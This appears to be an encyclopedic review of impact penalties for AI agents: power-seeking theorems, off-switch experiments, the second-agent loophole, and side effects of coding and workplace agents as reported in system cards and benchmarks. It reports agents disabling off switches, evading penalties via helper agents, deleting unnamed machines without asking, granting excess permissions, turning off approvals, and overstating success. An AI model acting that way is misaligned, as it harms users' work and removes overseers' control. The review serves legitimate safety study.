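The bonus for being able to return to the starting state failed wherever the task was irreversible. An agent that had picked up a coin could no longer return, so trapping the boxes didn't reduce its bonus any further. The exact future-task method caused no side effects in the three worlds where it could run. The network, which had a single hidden layer of 30 units, removed about two-thirds of the side effects in the largest world. These results support the idea behind the measure but also show that it depends heavily on accurate estimates of the agent's abilities.

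### Scores from overseers in place of abilities

Much of the more recent interest is in agents built from language models, for which nobody can calculate the best possible score on an auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replace the abilities with scores from a group of overseers:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

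where q_i is the score that overseer i gives to an action and a₀ is a cautious default action. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that returns a number. The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus λΔ.

Overman and Bayati adjust λ as multiplier methods do for a cost limit. After each action, they compare the loss (how bad the outcome was) with α, the rate of bad outcomes that the designer will accept. They raise λ if the loss exceeds α and lower it if the loss is smaller. They prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, provided the default action is always safe, the overseers' scores always distinguish it from the alternatives, and the agent observes each loss.

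They tested the method on text adventure games in which players face moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each action on criteria such as harm and honesty. In one game, the player without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and an average reward of 54. With a target violation rate of 15 per cent, the actual rate was 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the actual rate was 6.2 per cent and the reward fell to 39.5. The method also kept violations close to the chosen rate in a test on real software problems, where weaker models checked the work of a stronger coding agent.

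These results are encouraging for a penalty of this form, but the penalty now measures how differently the overseers judge two actions rather than how far the agent has changed the world, so its quality depends on the quality of their judgment. It also uses the absolute value of the difference. If every overseer gives the default action 7 out of 10, an action that they all rate at 9 has the same penalty as one that they all rate at 5. This mattered less in the games, because the default was the option with the fewest violations. Overman and Bayati add that a method that controls a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

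SafeLife therefore appears to be the largest setting in which one of the original measures, based on the agent's own abilities, has worked. It has billions of states, but it is a simulated grid with a built-in action for doing nothing.

### Whether human values come back in

*Low-impact agency* argues that choosing a measure brings back part of the problem of writing down what people value. In one example, an AI system works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that over a billion years this will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The deaths matter because people care about them more than about orbits, so no neutral description of large objects avoids this result.

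The experiments with random goals are the best answer to this argument. The five goals in the crate world and the single goal in SafeLife contained no information about what the designers wanted to protect, yet using them reduced the damage in both environments. So an agent can avoid some side effects without knowing what people value.

But the random goals depended on an already suitable description of the world. In the grid worlds, a state consisted of little more than the positions of the agent and a few objects, including the one to protect, so almost any goal defined on such states involved that object. A random goal defined on the positions of atoms would give a person no more weight than the same mass of rock. SafeLife gives some evidence that the description matters. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a random formula applied to a shrunken image, side effects fell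 by 48 per cent on the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly on the others.

Random goals are also more likely to miss small changes, however serious. In the simplified calculation, an action that closes off one state in a thousand would leave all five random goals unaffected about 99.5 per cent of the time, even if that state is the one in which a patient receives the right medicine. These tests favoured random goals because broken crates and ruined patterns are large parts of their small worlds.

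A further choice is whose abilities to count. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and future tasks protect the agent's own options. If a robot locks a door and keeps the key, it can still reach every room, so its measured loss would be close to zero even though the people outside can no longer get in. Armstrong and Levinstein's set of utility functions avoids this gap because it scores how the future turns out for people rather than what the agent could do. But it needs much more information about what people care about.

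Designers can use something between random goals and a full account of human values. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback which states deserve more weight. Turner and colleagues suggest first training a factory robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using those skills as auxiliary goals when it takes on a more ambitious job. The robot would then lose reward for breaking vases, making messes or damaging equipment, without a separate rule for each.

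This takes less work than writing a complete reward function, because the designer only has to name things that matter and the agent's model predicts how actions affect them. At the chemical plant, if keeping the fish in the river alive were an auxiliary goal, the toxic waste would incur a larger penalty than the oxygen. The designer would not need to know which substance was toxic, but the agent would, and someone would still have to think of including the fish as a goal.

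## Whether an impact penalty can limit a capable agent's power

Breaking a vase changes what an agent could later achieve, and so does gaining money, computers or control over an off switch. Some researchers have therefore hoped that an impact penalty might not only prevent accidental damage but also stop a very capable agent with the wrong goal from taking control away from people. *Impact Regularization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, lists this among the reasons to study such penalties.

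### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. More power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to gain power. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with different goals would converge on the same means.
2. Gaining power changes how well the agent could pursue many other goals.
3. A penalty on such changes therefore makes gaining power costly, even if nobody knows what is wrong with the agent's goal.
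4. If that cost is greater than the benefit to the agent, the agent leaves people in control, and they can correct its goal.

The second step follows almost directly from one definition of power, the average utility an agent can attain across many goals. The attainable-utility penalty averages the sizes of the changes in attainable utility for each auxiliary goal, and that average is never less than the size of the average change. If the auxiliary goals are a fair sample, an agent that raises its power 3 units above the baseline therefore causes a deviation of at least 3.

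The other steps are less certain. The penalty is unnecessary if agents do not usually seek power, and it fails if a capable agent can gain power without incurring the penalty or expects power to bring more reward than the penalty subtracts.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a problem that illustrates the aim, in which an AI system must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else". This is far beyond present technology, so a system that succeeded would be very capable. *Low-impact agency* adds that it would be steerable, because it did the task people chose, and safe, because it did nothing harmful. It could not, for example, seize every laboratory in the world to ensure success, or stop people from switching it off before it finished.

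The problem also shows why this is hard to achieve. A system that learned to copy cells could use the skill for many other goals, so a penalty on gaining abilities might be large even if the system only ever made two strawberries.

### What the theorem on power shows

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the first step into mathematical form. They define the power of a state s as

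POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)],

where V_R(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s under reward function R, and E is the average over many reward functions. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for being in s already, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to any of n states and stay there has a power of n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two states and 3/4 for three.

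The main theorem concerns where an agent will end up. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to shutdown, and the right path leads to three rooms, any of which the robot can stay in forever. The robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only its final state matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them and a room has it in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three-quarters of cases. With 999 rooms, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 99.9 per cent of cases.

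In the proof, swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of the rooms turns every reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome into one that makes that room the best outcome. Staying on is therefore optimal at least as often as shutdown, whatever the four rewards are. The same reasoning shows that most reward functions for Pac-Man make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although most of them look nothing like the game's score.

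The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one. Irregular chance events can break this symmetry.
- "Most" gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards, whereas real designers try to choose good ones.

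Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power, and that they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

Even an optimal agent does not always choose the more powerful position. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes an example in which one action keeps three final states available and another keeps only two of the same three. The first action leads to more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a longer route to a state that the second action also reaches.

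Turner later tried to drop the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers any decision procedure that people can redirect by changing a setting. In one example, a procedure chooses outcome A if its setting is 1 and outcome B if it is 2 to 6. It optimises nothing, but five of its six settings lead to B. If B stands for the many outcomes in which an agent survives, most settings lead to survival. A procedure that chose A at every setting would not have this tendency. Turner now calls the optimal-policy approach "misleading as an alignment frame" and thinks the later result is more likely to apply to real agents.

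Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines several such theorems and argues that they do not establish the kind of power-seeking that fears of catastrophe require. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that they will. He proves that if one option lets an agent do everything a second option allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first.

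But most real choices involve a trade-off. Money spent on a factory cannot also pay for a laboratory, and which one gives an agent more useful power depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about such choices, though he expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. So the first step of the argument is stronger for the agents that cause the most concern than for ordinary ones.

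### Power, reachability and empowerment

Power is easy to confuse with related measures. Suppose a robot can enter two rooms and stay in either, and then finds a key that opens two more. What the robot has gained is different under each measure.

| Measure | What it measures | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility of being in room A | Success at one goal | 1 | 1 |
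| Power, with random rewards from 0 to 1 | Average success over many goals | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Relative reachability penalty | Average loss of access to states | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | How far the robot's actions determine what it later observes | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations. In a deterministic world, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, since an agent with little control over the world should not be able to do much damage.

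"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why penalising an agent's empowerment, measured as the information its actions can transmit to its environment, is a poor way to limit its power. A switch that can cut off electricity to a million homes has two positions, so it adds at most one bit. A dial with 1,024 distinguishable settings for a single lamp adds ten. If the agent had to give up one of them, the penalty would favour keeping the switch. The penalty can also encourage damage, because an agent that smashes a vase no longer has the option of smashing it later.

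The number of bits also depends on how engineers describe the agent's actions, as Turner and colleagues point out. A robot that enters a four-digit code as one action has about 13.3 bits of choice per step, while one that enters a digit at a time has about 3.3, although both can open the same safe. Power depends instead on what the agent could achieve. But the definition of power assumes that the agent acts optimally, so it can include abilities that the agent does not know how to use. By this definition, a person buying a lottery ticket could have the power to win because some policy would pick the winning ticket, even though the buyer does not know which ticket that is.

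In robotics, low empowerment can be the danger, since a robot on its back can do little to change its situation. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) therefore proposes a penalty for entering states with low empowerment, from which the robot is unlikely to recover. Rifel plans to test the penalty on a pendulum and then on a robot that picks up and places objects, but has not reported results. The penalty makes sense for a robot that might fall over, but it would give a very capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

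### The off-switch experiment

The off-switch world from *Conservative Agency* showed why the penalty needs rollouts. It also tests whether an impact penalty makes an agent accept shutdown. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but it cannot get there in the two steps before shutdown. The desired behaviour is to leave the switch alone and give up the reward.

Turner and colleagues found that whether the agent disabled its off switch depended on whether the penalty counted gains as well as losses. Suppose the agent could score 10 on each auxiliary goal if it stayed on and 0 if it were off. If it does nothing, it will be switched off, so the baseline is 0. Disabling the switch then produces a deviation of |0 − 10| = 10 if the measure counts all changes, but max(0 − 10, 0) = 0 if it counts only losses, because the agent has only gained.

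The agent left the off switch alone when the penalty counted all changes relative to a baseline of inaction since the start. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in their own tests, but the agent disabled the switch under loss-only versions of both relative reachability and attainable utility. It also left the switch alone under the full attainable-utility method, which uses stepwise inaction and rollouts. Such a penalty does not encourage the agent to switch itself off either, because it counts shutdown as a loss if the agent would otherwise stay on.

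The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty they tried with that baseline, while in Turner and colleagues' test, it disabled the switch unless the scale factor was above 1. The result also depended on how the researchers represented shutdown. The pattern did not appear in another test world, where an interrupted agent became stuck and the episode continued. The successful agents had a perfect model of a tiny grid, so these experiments show that the incentive can work but not that it would be reliable in a complicated world.

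But counting gains also discourages useful changes, such as mending a lift, because the penalty applies to any new ability much as it does to power gained for its own sake. A designer could lower the scale factor to permit useful work, but this would also reduce the penalty for disabling the off switch.

### Building a second agent

Armstrong identified a way for an agent to avoid this kind of penalty. Suppose a robot could score 5 on each auxiliary goal. It builds a helper that will pursue the robot's task but ignore anything else the robot wants. The robot can still score 5 on each goal, so the penalty is zero, even if the helper then takes over the factory. If the helper obeyed the robot, the robot's attainable utility would rise and the robot would be penalized. The method therefore works only if the robot gives up control of the helper and the helper does not interfere with the robot.

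*Low-impact agency* explains that the weakness affects measures that refer to the agent's own abilities. According to Armstrong's analysis, a second agent can get round a penalty for gaining abilities but not a penalty for losing them. This creates a dilemma, because penalties that count gains did better in the off-switch experiment.

Penalizing only losses would not be enough, because a very powerful agent could cause great damage and still keep its own options open. Forbidding the agent to build other agents would not solve the problem either, because it could persuade a person to build them.

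A better reply is to measure the state of the world directly. Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of questions would detect a factory takeover whether the robot or its helper carried it out. But designers would then have to choose a description of the world that covers what people care about. Random auxiliary goals were attractive because they seemed to avoid much of that work. The objection gets more serious as agents become more capable, since they will probably get better at building or persuading other agents.

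### A distorted model of the world

An agent can only estimate its impact using its own model of the world. Suppose a plan earns 100 and causes a deviation of 3, and the penalty's scale factor is 50. An agent that estimates the deviation correctly values the plan at 100 − 150 = −50 and rejects it. If the agent's model gave a deviation of only 0.5, it would value the plan at 100 − 25 = 75 and go ahead.

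*Low-impact agency* argues that an agent may have a stronger incentive to distort a model that estimates its impact than to tamper with its reward signal. Tampering with the signal raises the agent's reward, but a false estimate of impact also frees it to pursue its goal in the real world.

One reply is that an agent that uses its current, accurate model to judge plans would foresee the damage a distorted model would let it do, and so reject the distortion. Planning this way would keep the agent from choosing to distort its model, but training could still favour errors that happen to make the penalty smaller.

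Honest learning can cause a similar problem. A person who loses their faith may stop considering private blasphemy serious. An agent's idea of impact could also change as it learns about the world, until it no longer matches what people mean by the word.

The review suggests training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, so that the training doesn't change the agent's world model. But the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, as the Road Runner agent did with its Blocker. In 2023, the review found little research on either kind of distortion.

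### Small steps and large tasks

A penalty that stops one large change may allow many small ones. In the original attainable-utility formula, the designer can divide the penalty by the agent's current total ability. With this division, if an agent's measured ability grew a thousandfold in a single step, the penalty would be 999 times the scale factor. If the ability instead grew by 1 per cent per step, each step's penalty would be 0.01 times the scale factor. The same thousandfold increase would take about 695 steps, and the penalties would total only about 7 times the scale factor.

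If the agent could foresee this growth from the start, the penalty for each step might be even smaller, because the penalty compares taking a step now with waiting, and an agent that waits can usually take the step later. Rollouts help, but only if they extend far enough into the future.

Turner and colleagues also let the designer divide the penalty by the penalty for some mild action. If that divisor is fixed, the small steps incur the same total penalty as the single large one. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start also counts earlier changes, but it restores the incentive to undo useful work.

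Neither change deals with large numbers of agents. If a million copies of a trading agent each buy a few shares in the same company, each copy compares the world with one in which it buys nothing and the other 999,999 still buy their shares, so its own contribution looks negligible even if the copies together take control of the company.

The opposite problem arises when a task is meant to have a large impact. Ending an epidemic changes millions of lives, so a penalty strong enough to prevent a takeover may also stop an agent from ending an epidemic. *Low-impact agency* suggests ruling out high-impact actions only when their value is low or uncertain. Under this rule, an agent would not restrain someone merely because it predicted that they might commit a crime. But the agent would have to estimate value reliably, and the penalty was supposed to work even if the agent's values were wrong.

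Alternatively, the agent could design a vaccine and let people decide whether to make it. But if the agent predicted that they would, the penalty would still count the lives the vaccine changed as part of the agent's impact.

### Competition from agents without a penalty

A penalty can also make an agent less useful, a loss that AI safety researchers call an alignment tax. In one of the text adventure games that Overman and Bayati used, the stricter target for violations reduced the agent's reward by about a quarter, while the looser one did not reduce it. A company whose rivals accepted more risk would have a commercial reason to choose the looser target or remove the penalty.

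The SafeLife experiments are somewhat encouraging, because the penalty reduced reward on only one of the four tasks. But those tasks did not require the agent to gain power. The penalty is likely to reduce performance most on tasks where extra resources or abilities would help most, and competitors would also gain most from using an unrestricted agent on those tasks.

Even a perfect penalty would restrict only the agents that had it. If another company released an agent that sought control, a penalised agent might be unable to stop it without having a large impact of its own. The developers would need a way to ensure that their competitors' agents were also restricted, which a change to one agent's reward cannot provide.

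### Stopgap, component or dead end

*Low-impact agency* supports impact penalties mainly as a stopgap, calling them a promising path "at least in the medium term". Its main argument is that people agree more about impact than about values. Gandhi and Hitler would both have recognised the invasion of Poland as a major event, although they would have judged it very differently. Designers could also be cautious and count an action as high-impact if anyone would consider it so. The measure does not have to be accurate for every extreme outcome, as long as it steers the agent away from such outcomes.

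Other researchers see an impact penalty as one component of a safer system. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues said their approach provided some necessary ingredients but was not a complete solution. In 2026, Overman and Bayati used a penalty as one such component, to help weaker overseers control a stronger agent. This is a more modest aim than making an agent with the wrong goal safe, and the evidence for it is better.

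Turner, who did much to develop attainable utility, came to think that impact measures were not very useful for aligning AI. Another researcher in the field, who had also moved on to other work, agreed but thought the measures were useful for clearing up confusion. Most of the posts LessWrong lists on the subject date from 2018 to 2020. This loss of interest does not refute the idea, but the problem of the second agent is a good reason to doubt that penalizing an agent's own abilities could be the only safeguard on a very capable system.

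Some researchers would rather give an agent the goal of increasing people's power than penalise it for increasing its own. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) studies an agent that moderately favours actions that increase a combined measure of human power. The results suggest that it would manage resources fairly and sustainably. But it might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let them pause it, if this increased human power overall. The paper leaves open whether such behaviour, which the off-switch experiment was designed to detect, would be undesirable.

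*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that agents based on human power might still be safer than agents that maximise an ordinary reward. Its methods do not yet work in large environments with real people, and it calls for independent researchers to try to make the whole approach fail.

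## Unwanted changes made by software agents

Agents built from language models now edit files, run commands, send messages and buy things, and they also cause side effects. The state of an agent's environment is everything its tools can alter, such as files, database records, a mailbox and access permissions. The natural baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had not run, including any changes other people made in the meantime.

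Whether a change is reversible often depends on whether a copy exists somewhere else.

| Change | Example | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | The agent removes a folder that it takes for rubbish | A copy that the agent did not delete as well |
| Overwritten work | The agent saves its own version of a file over a colleague's | An earlier saved version |
| Sent message | The agent emails a price list to the wrong client | Nothing, though an apology may limit the damage |
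| Changed permissions | The agent turns off a rule that requires approval | Turning the rule back on, which does not undo what happened while it was off |

### Tidying a shared repository

Programmers keep their code in a repository, a folder whose history is recorded by a program such as Git. Git can restore any version that somebody has committed, which means saved to that history. It generally can't restore edits that nobody has committed. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a repository that contains:

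- 40 temporary files left over from the last build, which the next build will recreate;
- 30 lines that a colleague has added to an existing file but not committed;
- a new test file by the same colleague that Git does not track yet.

Two standard commands would tidy the folder. One deletes every file Git does not track, and the other returns the remaining files to their last committed version. Together they would also destroy both pieces of the colleague's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document for a coding model, warns that simple instructions like "clean the folder" can hide such dangerous commands. A careful agent would first list what has changed, delete only the 40 temporary files and ask about the rest.

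An impact penalty would not reliably produce this behaviour. If the colleague is still typing while the agent works, a starting-state baseline counts each new line as a deviation, so the agent has a reason to remove it, just as the agent in the sushi restaurant had a reason to take the dish. An inaction baseline avoids this because the colleague would have typed the same lines if the agent had done nothing.

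The deviation measure causes more trouble. If it counts changed files, the careful agent has a deviation of 40 and the careless one 42. Suppose the extra care reduces the agent's reward by 1. The agent will take that care only if the scale factor is above 0.5, and at that setting the penalty for the 40 harmless deletions is more than 20. It will therefore tidy the folder only if the reward for the job, before that reduction, is more than 21.

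Relative reachability fails in a different way, because it measures lost access to states rather than lost information. An agent that can write files can write any text, so some policy would retype the colleague's 30 lines exactly. As with the lottery ticket, the measure therefore treats the lines as recoverable even though the agent may never have read them and so would not know what to type.

There are also far too many states to add up. A 1,000-byte text file can have 256¹⁰⁰⁰ different contents, a number with more than 2,400 digits, whereas the SafeLife worlds had billions of states.

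### Training an agent to leave other people's work alone

Developers have mostly trained the model to be careful instead. OpenAI noticed that the models behind Codex, its coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during their work. During reinforcement learning for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added instructions for the agent to ask the user about conflicts before continuing.

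To check the result, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. It later added a harder test, in which an agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without touching the user's. The table gives the scores OpenAI reported for both tests in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), where 1 is the highest possible score.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Harder test: perfect reversion | Harder test: user's work preserved |
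|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the improvement in the first column but noted that, at 88 per cent, the model still failed to avoid destruction in 12 per cent of cases. The other two columns are more worrying, because GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor at leaving a user's edits alone but worse at separating the user's work from its own. The training seems to have taught it to be careful in one kind of situation but not to protect the user's work in general. OpenAI then trained its agents on the harder task as well, and GPT-5.5 did much better.

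An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score for avoiding unwanted changes, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports how often a model finishes a difficult task without overwriting anything it should have kept. These scores come from a version of the test that places a user's changes where they are likely to cause conflict, and they are not directly comparable with the earlier scores.

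| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was slightly less careful than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had previously relied on extra instructions to be cautious but trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them, which may explain part of the difference.

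### Damage outside the test

These scores come from tests that OpenAI designed to be difficult, so they do not show how often agents destroy work in ordinary use. The first of two cases from 2026 is described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It stopped programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

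In the second case, users had given the agent full access to their computers without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, GPT-5.6 tried to redefine the setting for the location of a user's home folder and accidentally deleted the whole folder. OpenAI described this as an honest mistake that had happened in "a handful" of cases.

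To estimate how common serious overreach is, OpenAI replays real tasks from its staff. It takes an old conversation with Codex and lets a new model produce the final turn, while another model imitates the computer's responses. A monitoring model then reads the new model's reasoning and grades any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

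By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved worse than GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspected that this was partly because Sol was more persistent and would pursue a user's goal to the point of doing things the user had not intended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged Sol at level 3 or above 73 times and the next model, Astra, 34 times.

Astra's flag rate is about 0.06 per cent, which would still mean about 630 flags in a million tasks. In one flagged case, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing tests and merge the repairs. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the approval step for each action. This let the helper do far more than its job required, although nothing was deleted.

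### Purchases, messages and permissions

The same card reports a broader test in simulated workplaces, where agents used email, messaging, web browsers and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and some resources were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval. The table gives the percentage of unwanted outcomes.

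| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data disclosed outside | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

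The rate for each outcome presumably covers only the tasks that tested for it, since one of these rates exceeds the overall rate. Destructive actions were among the rarer failures, even for Sol. Purchases, disclosures and messages were much more common, and they are often harder to reverse than a deleted file. A developer that tested only for lost data would miss most of these failures.

OpenAI designed, ran and graded all these tests, and it trains its models on similar situations. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, so some of Astra's good behaviour may not carry over to real work.

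Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also observed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected customers in 2026, was willing to take misaligned actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page of third-party notes on the model's system card, the company uses "reckless" to mean ignoring explicit or commonsense safety constraints. The notes describe the model as the best aligned that Anthropic had released, but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. This is partly because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, and partly because it chooses more complex methods, which are harder for people to check at a glance. *Claude Code*, another page of the notes, describes a test of destructiveness that Anthropic based on real transcripts of its coding agent.

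### An independent benchmark

Researchers outside the companies have built tests too. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, present BACKDROP, a benchmark of 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps. They ran each task in its original form and again with up to four everyday hazards, which gave 3,678 variants. Because the instruction and the correct result stay the same, any drop in performance must come from the agent's surroundings. The hazards are:

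- a message from somebody other than the user that asks for a change to the task, such as a different password;
- text in a record that tells whoever reads it to do something unrelated;
- a suggestion to change something in an app that the task does not require;
- an error message that does not reveal whether the agent's last action went through.

The last hazard, retrying after an error, can cause harm even if the agent has understood the task perfectly. Suppose an agent sends a friend 50 dollars and gets an error. If the payment went through and the agent tries again, the friend receives 100. The agent should check the balance before retrying.

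Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5 per cent without hazards to 31.3 per cent with all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6 to 56.0 per cent. The message from another person was the most damaging hazard on average, causing agents to fail 42.2 per cent of the tasks they had otherwise completed. These figures measure failed tasks, not side effects. A separate grader in BACKDROP checks for writes to apps outside the task and for irreversible effects beyond its scope, and it can flag a run that the ordinary evaluation counts as a success.

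Most tests of agent safety are small, as Lia and Dipta's list of related benchmarks shows. OS-Harm, which covers desktop computers, has 150 tasks, OpenAgentSafety has 356 and ST-WebAgentBench has 375. If a harmful action occurred once in every 1,600 tasks, as Astra's level-3 flags did, a benchmark of 375 tasks would probably contain no examples.

### How many tools can change things

The danger also depends on what developers connect to their agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly available tools that work with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents access to other software. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and action tools, which modify something directly. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of total usage. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work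 such as editing files, but some allowed financial transactions.

Stein estimated usage from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called a tool. The 65 per cent figure includes edits that are easy to reverse, so it does not measure the share of tools that can do permanent damage. A precise count of irreversible tools may not be possible, because much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The same tool can rename a file or empty a bank account, so the potential damage depends on how the agent uses it and which accounts it can reach.

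### Learned caution compared with a formal penalty

Learned caution uses the information about people that a language model already has from its training. A model trained on a lot of text about programming can distinguish a half-finished test file, which matters to somebody, from leftover build files, which do not. Penalties based on random auxiliary goals or a count of changed files cannot make that distinction.

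Engineers can't inspect learned caution as a formula or prove that it will hold in the next situation. OpenAI's reward for leaving a user's edits alone covers only one listed harm, and developers have to hope that the model generalises from it to others. The evidence that models do so is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex did not generalise well to the harder reversion test, and Sol deleted work on machines that nobody had named, even though its training had included avoiding overwrites. Scores rose between some successive models and fell between others.

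With a formal penalty, it is at least clear what is being measured. Overman and Bayati try to combine a formula with a language model's judgement by comparing overseers' scores for an action with their scores for a cautious default. Their proof requires the agent to observe each loss, but in the repository, nobody may notice the loss until the colleague comes back from holiday. Until then, the method would treat the deletion as harmless and might even relax the penalty.

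Learned caution is the more practical of the two for agents that work on ordinary computers, because developers can apply it without listing states or calculating abilities. But a model that is usually careful will still sometimes be wrong about which files matter, so developers also need protection that does not depend on the model's judgement.

### Undo, backups and confirmation

Engineers can reduce the harm from a mistake by making the action reversible. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that a folder is rubbish, but a colleague would need 16 hours to recreate its contents if the agent is wrong. Deleting the folder would lose the colleague almost ten minutes on average (1 per cent of 16 hours), while copying it somewhere safe first may take a few seconds. The agent can decide to make the copy without knowing how much the folder is worth, as long as it knows the folder might be worth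 something.

In the repository, the agent could copy the whole folder before it starts, or move files to a bin instead of deleting them. The copy has to be where the agent will not damage it. In the cases that The Decoder reported, a backup inside the home folder would have disappeared with everything else. Somebody also has to notice the loss while the copy still exists, and the agent's own report may not reveal it. In BACKDROP, the agent overstated its success in 27.4 per cent of runs without hazards and 61.4 per cent of runs with all four hazards.

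A sandbox protects whatever is outside it. By default, OpenAI restricts Codex to editing files in the current project, which should have prevented the loss of the home folders. This restriction would not protect the colleague's uncommitted work, which is inside the project.

Some actions can't be undone. A mail program can hold a message for ten minutes before sending it, but a backup can't reverse the disclosure of a confidential document once somebody has read it. The agent can ask for confirmation before taking such actions. In the workplace test, the confirmation policy reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. It made much less difference to Astra, which was already more careful.

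Asking for confirmation is less reliable when the user gets too many prompts. If an agent asks separately about each of the 40 temporary files, the user may stop reading the prompts and approve deleting the colleague's test file too. It would be easier for the user to answer well if the agent asked once about all the temporary files and separately about the colleague's file. An OpenAI test environment counts unnecessary permission requests as a fault, because an agent can also use them to avoid doing its task.

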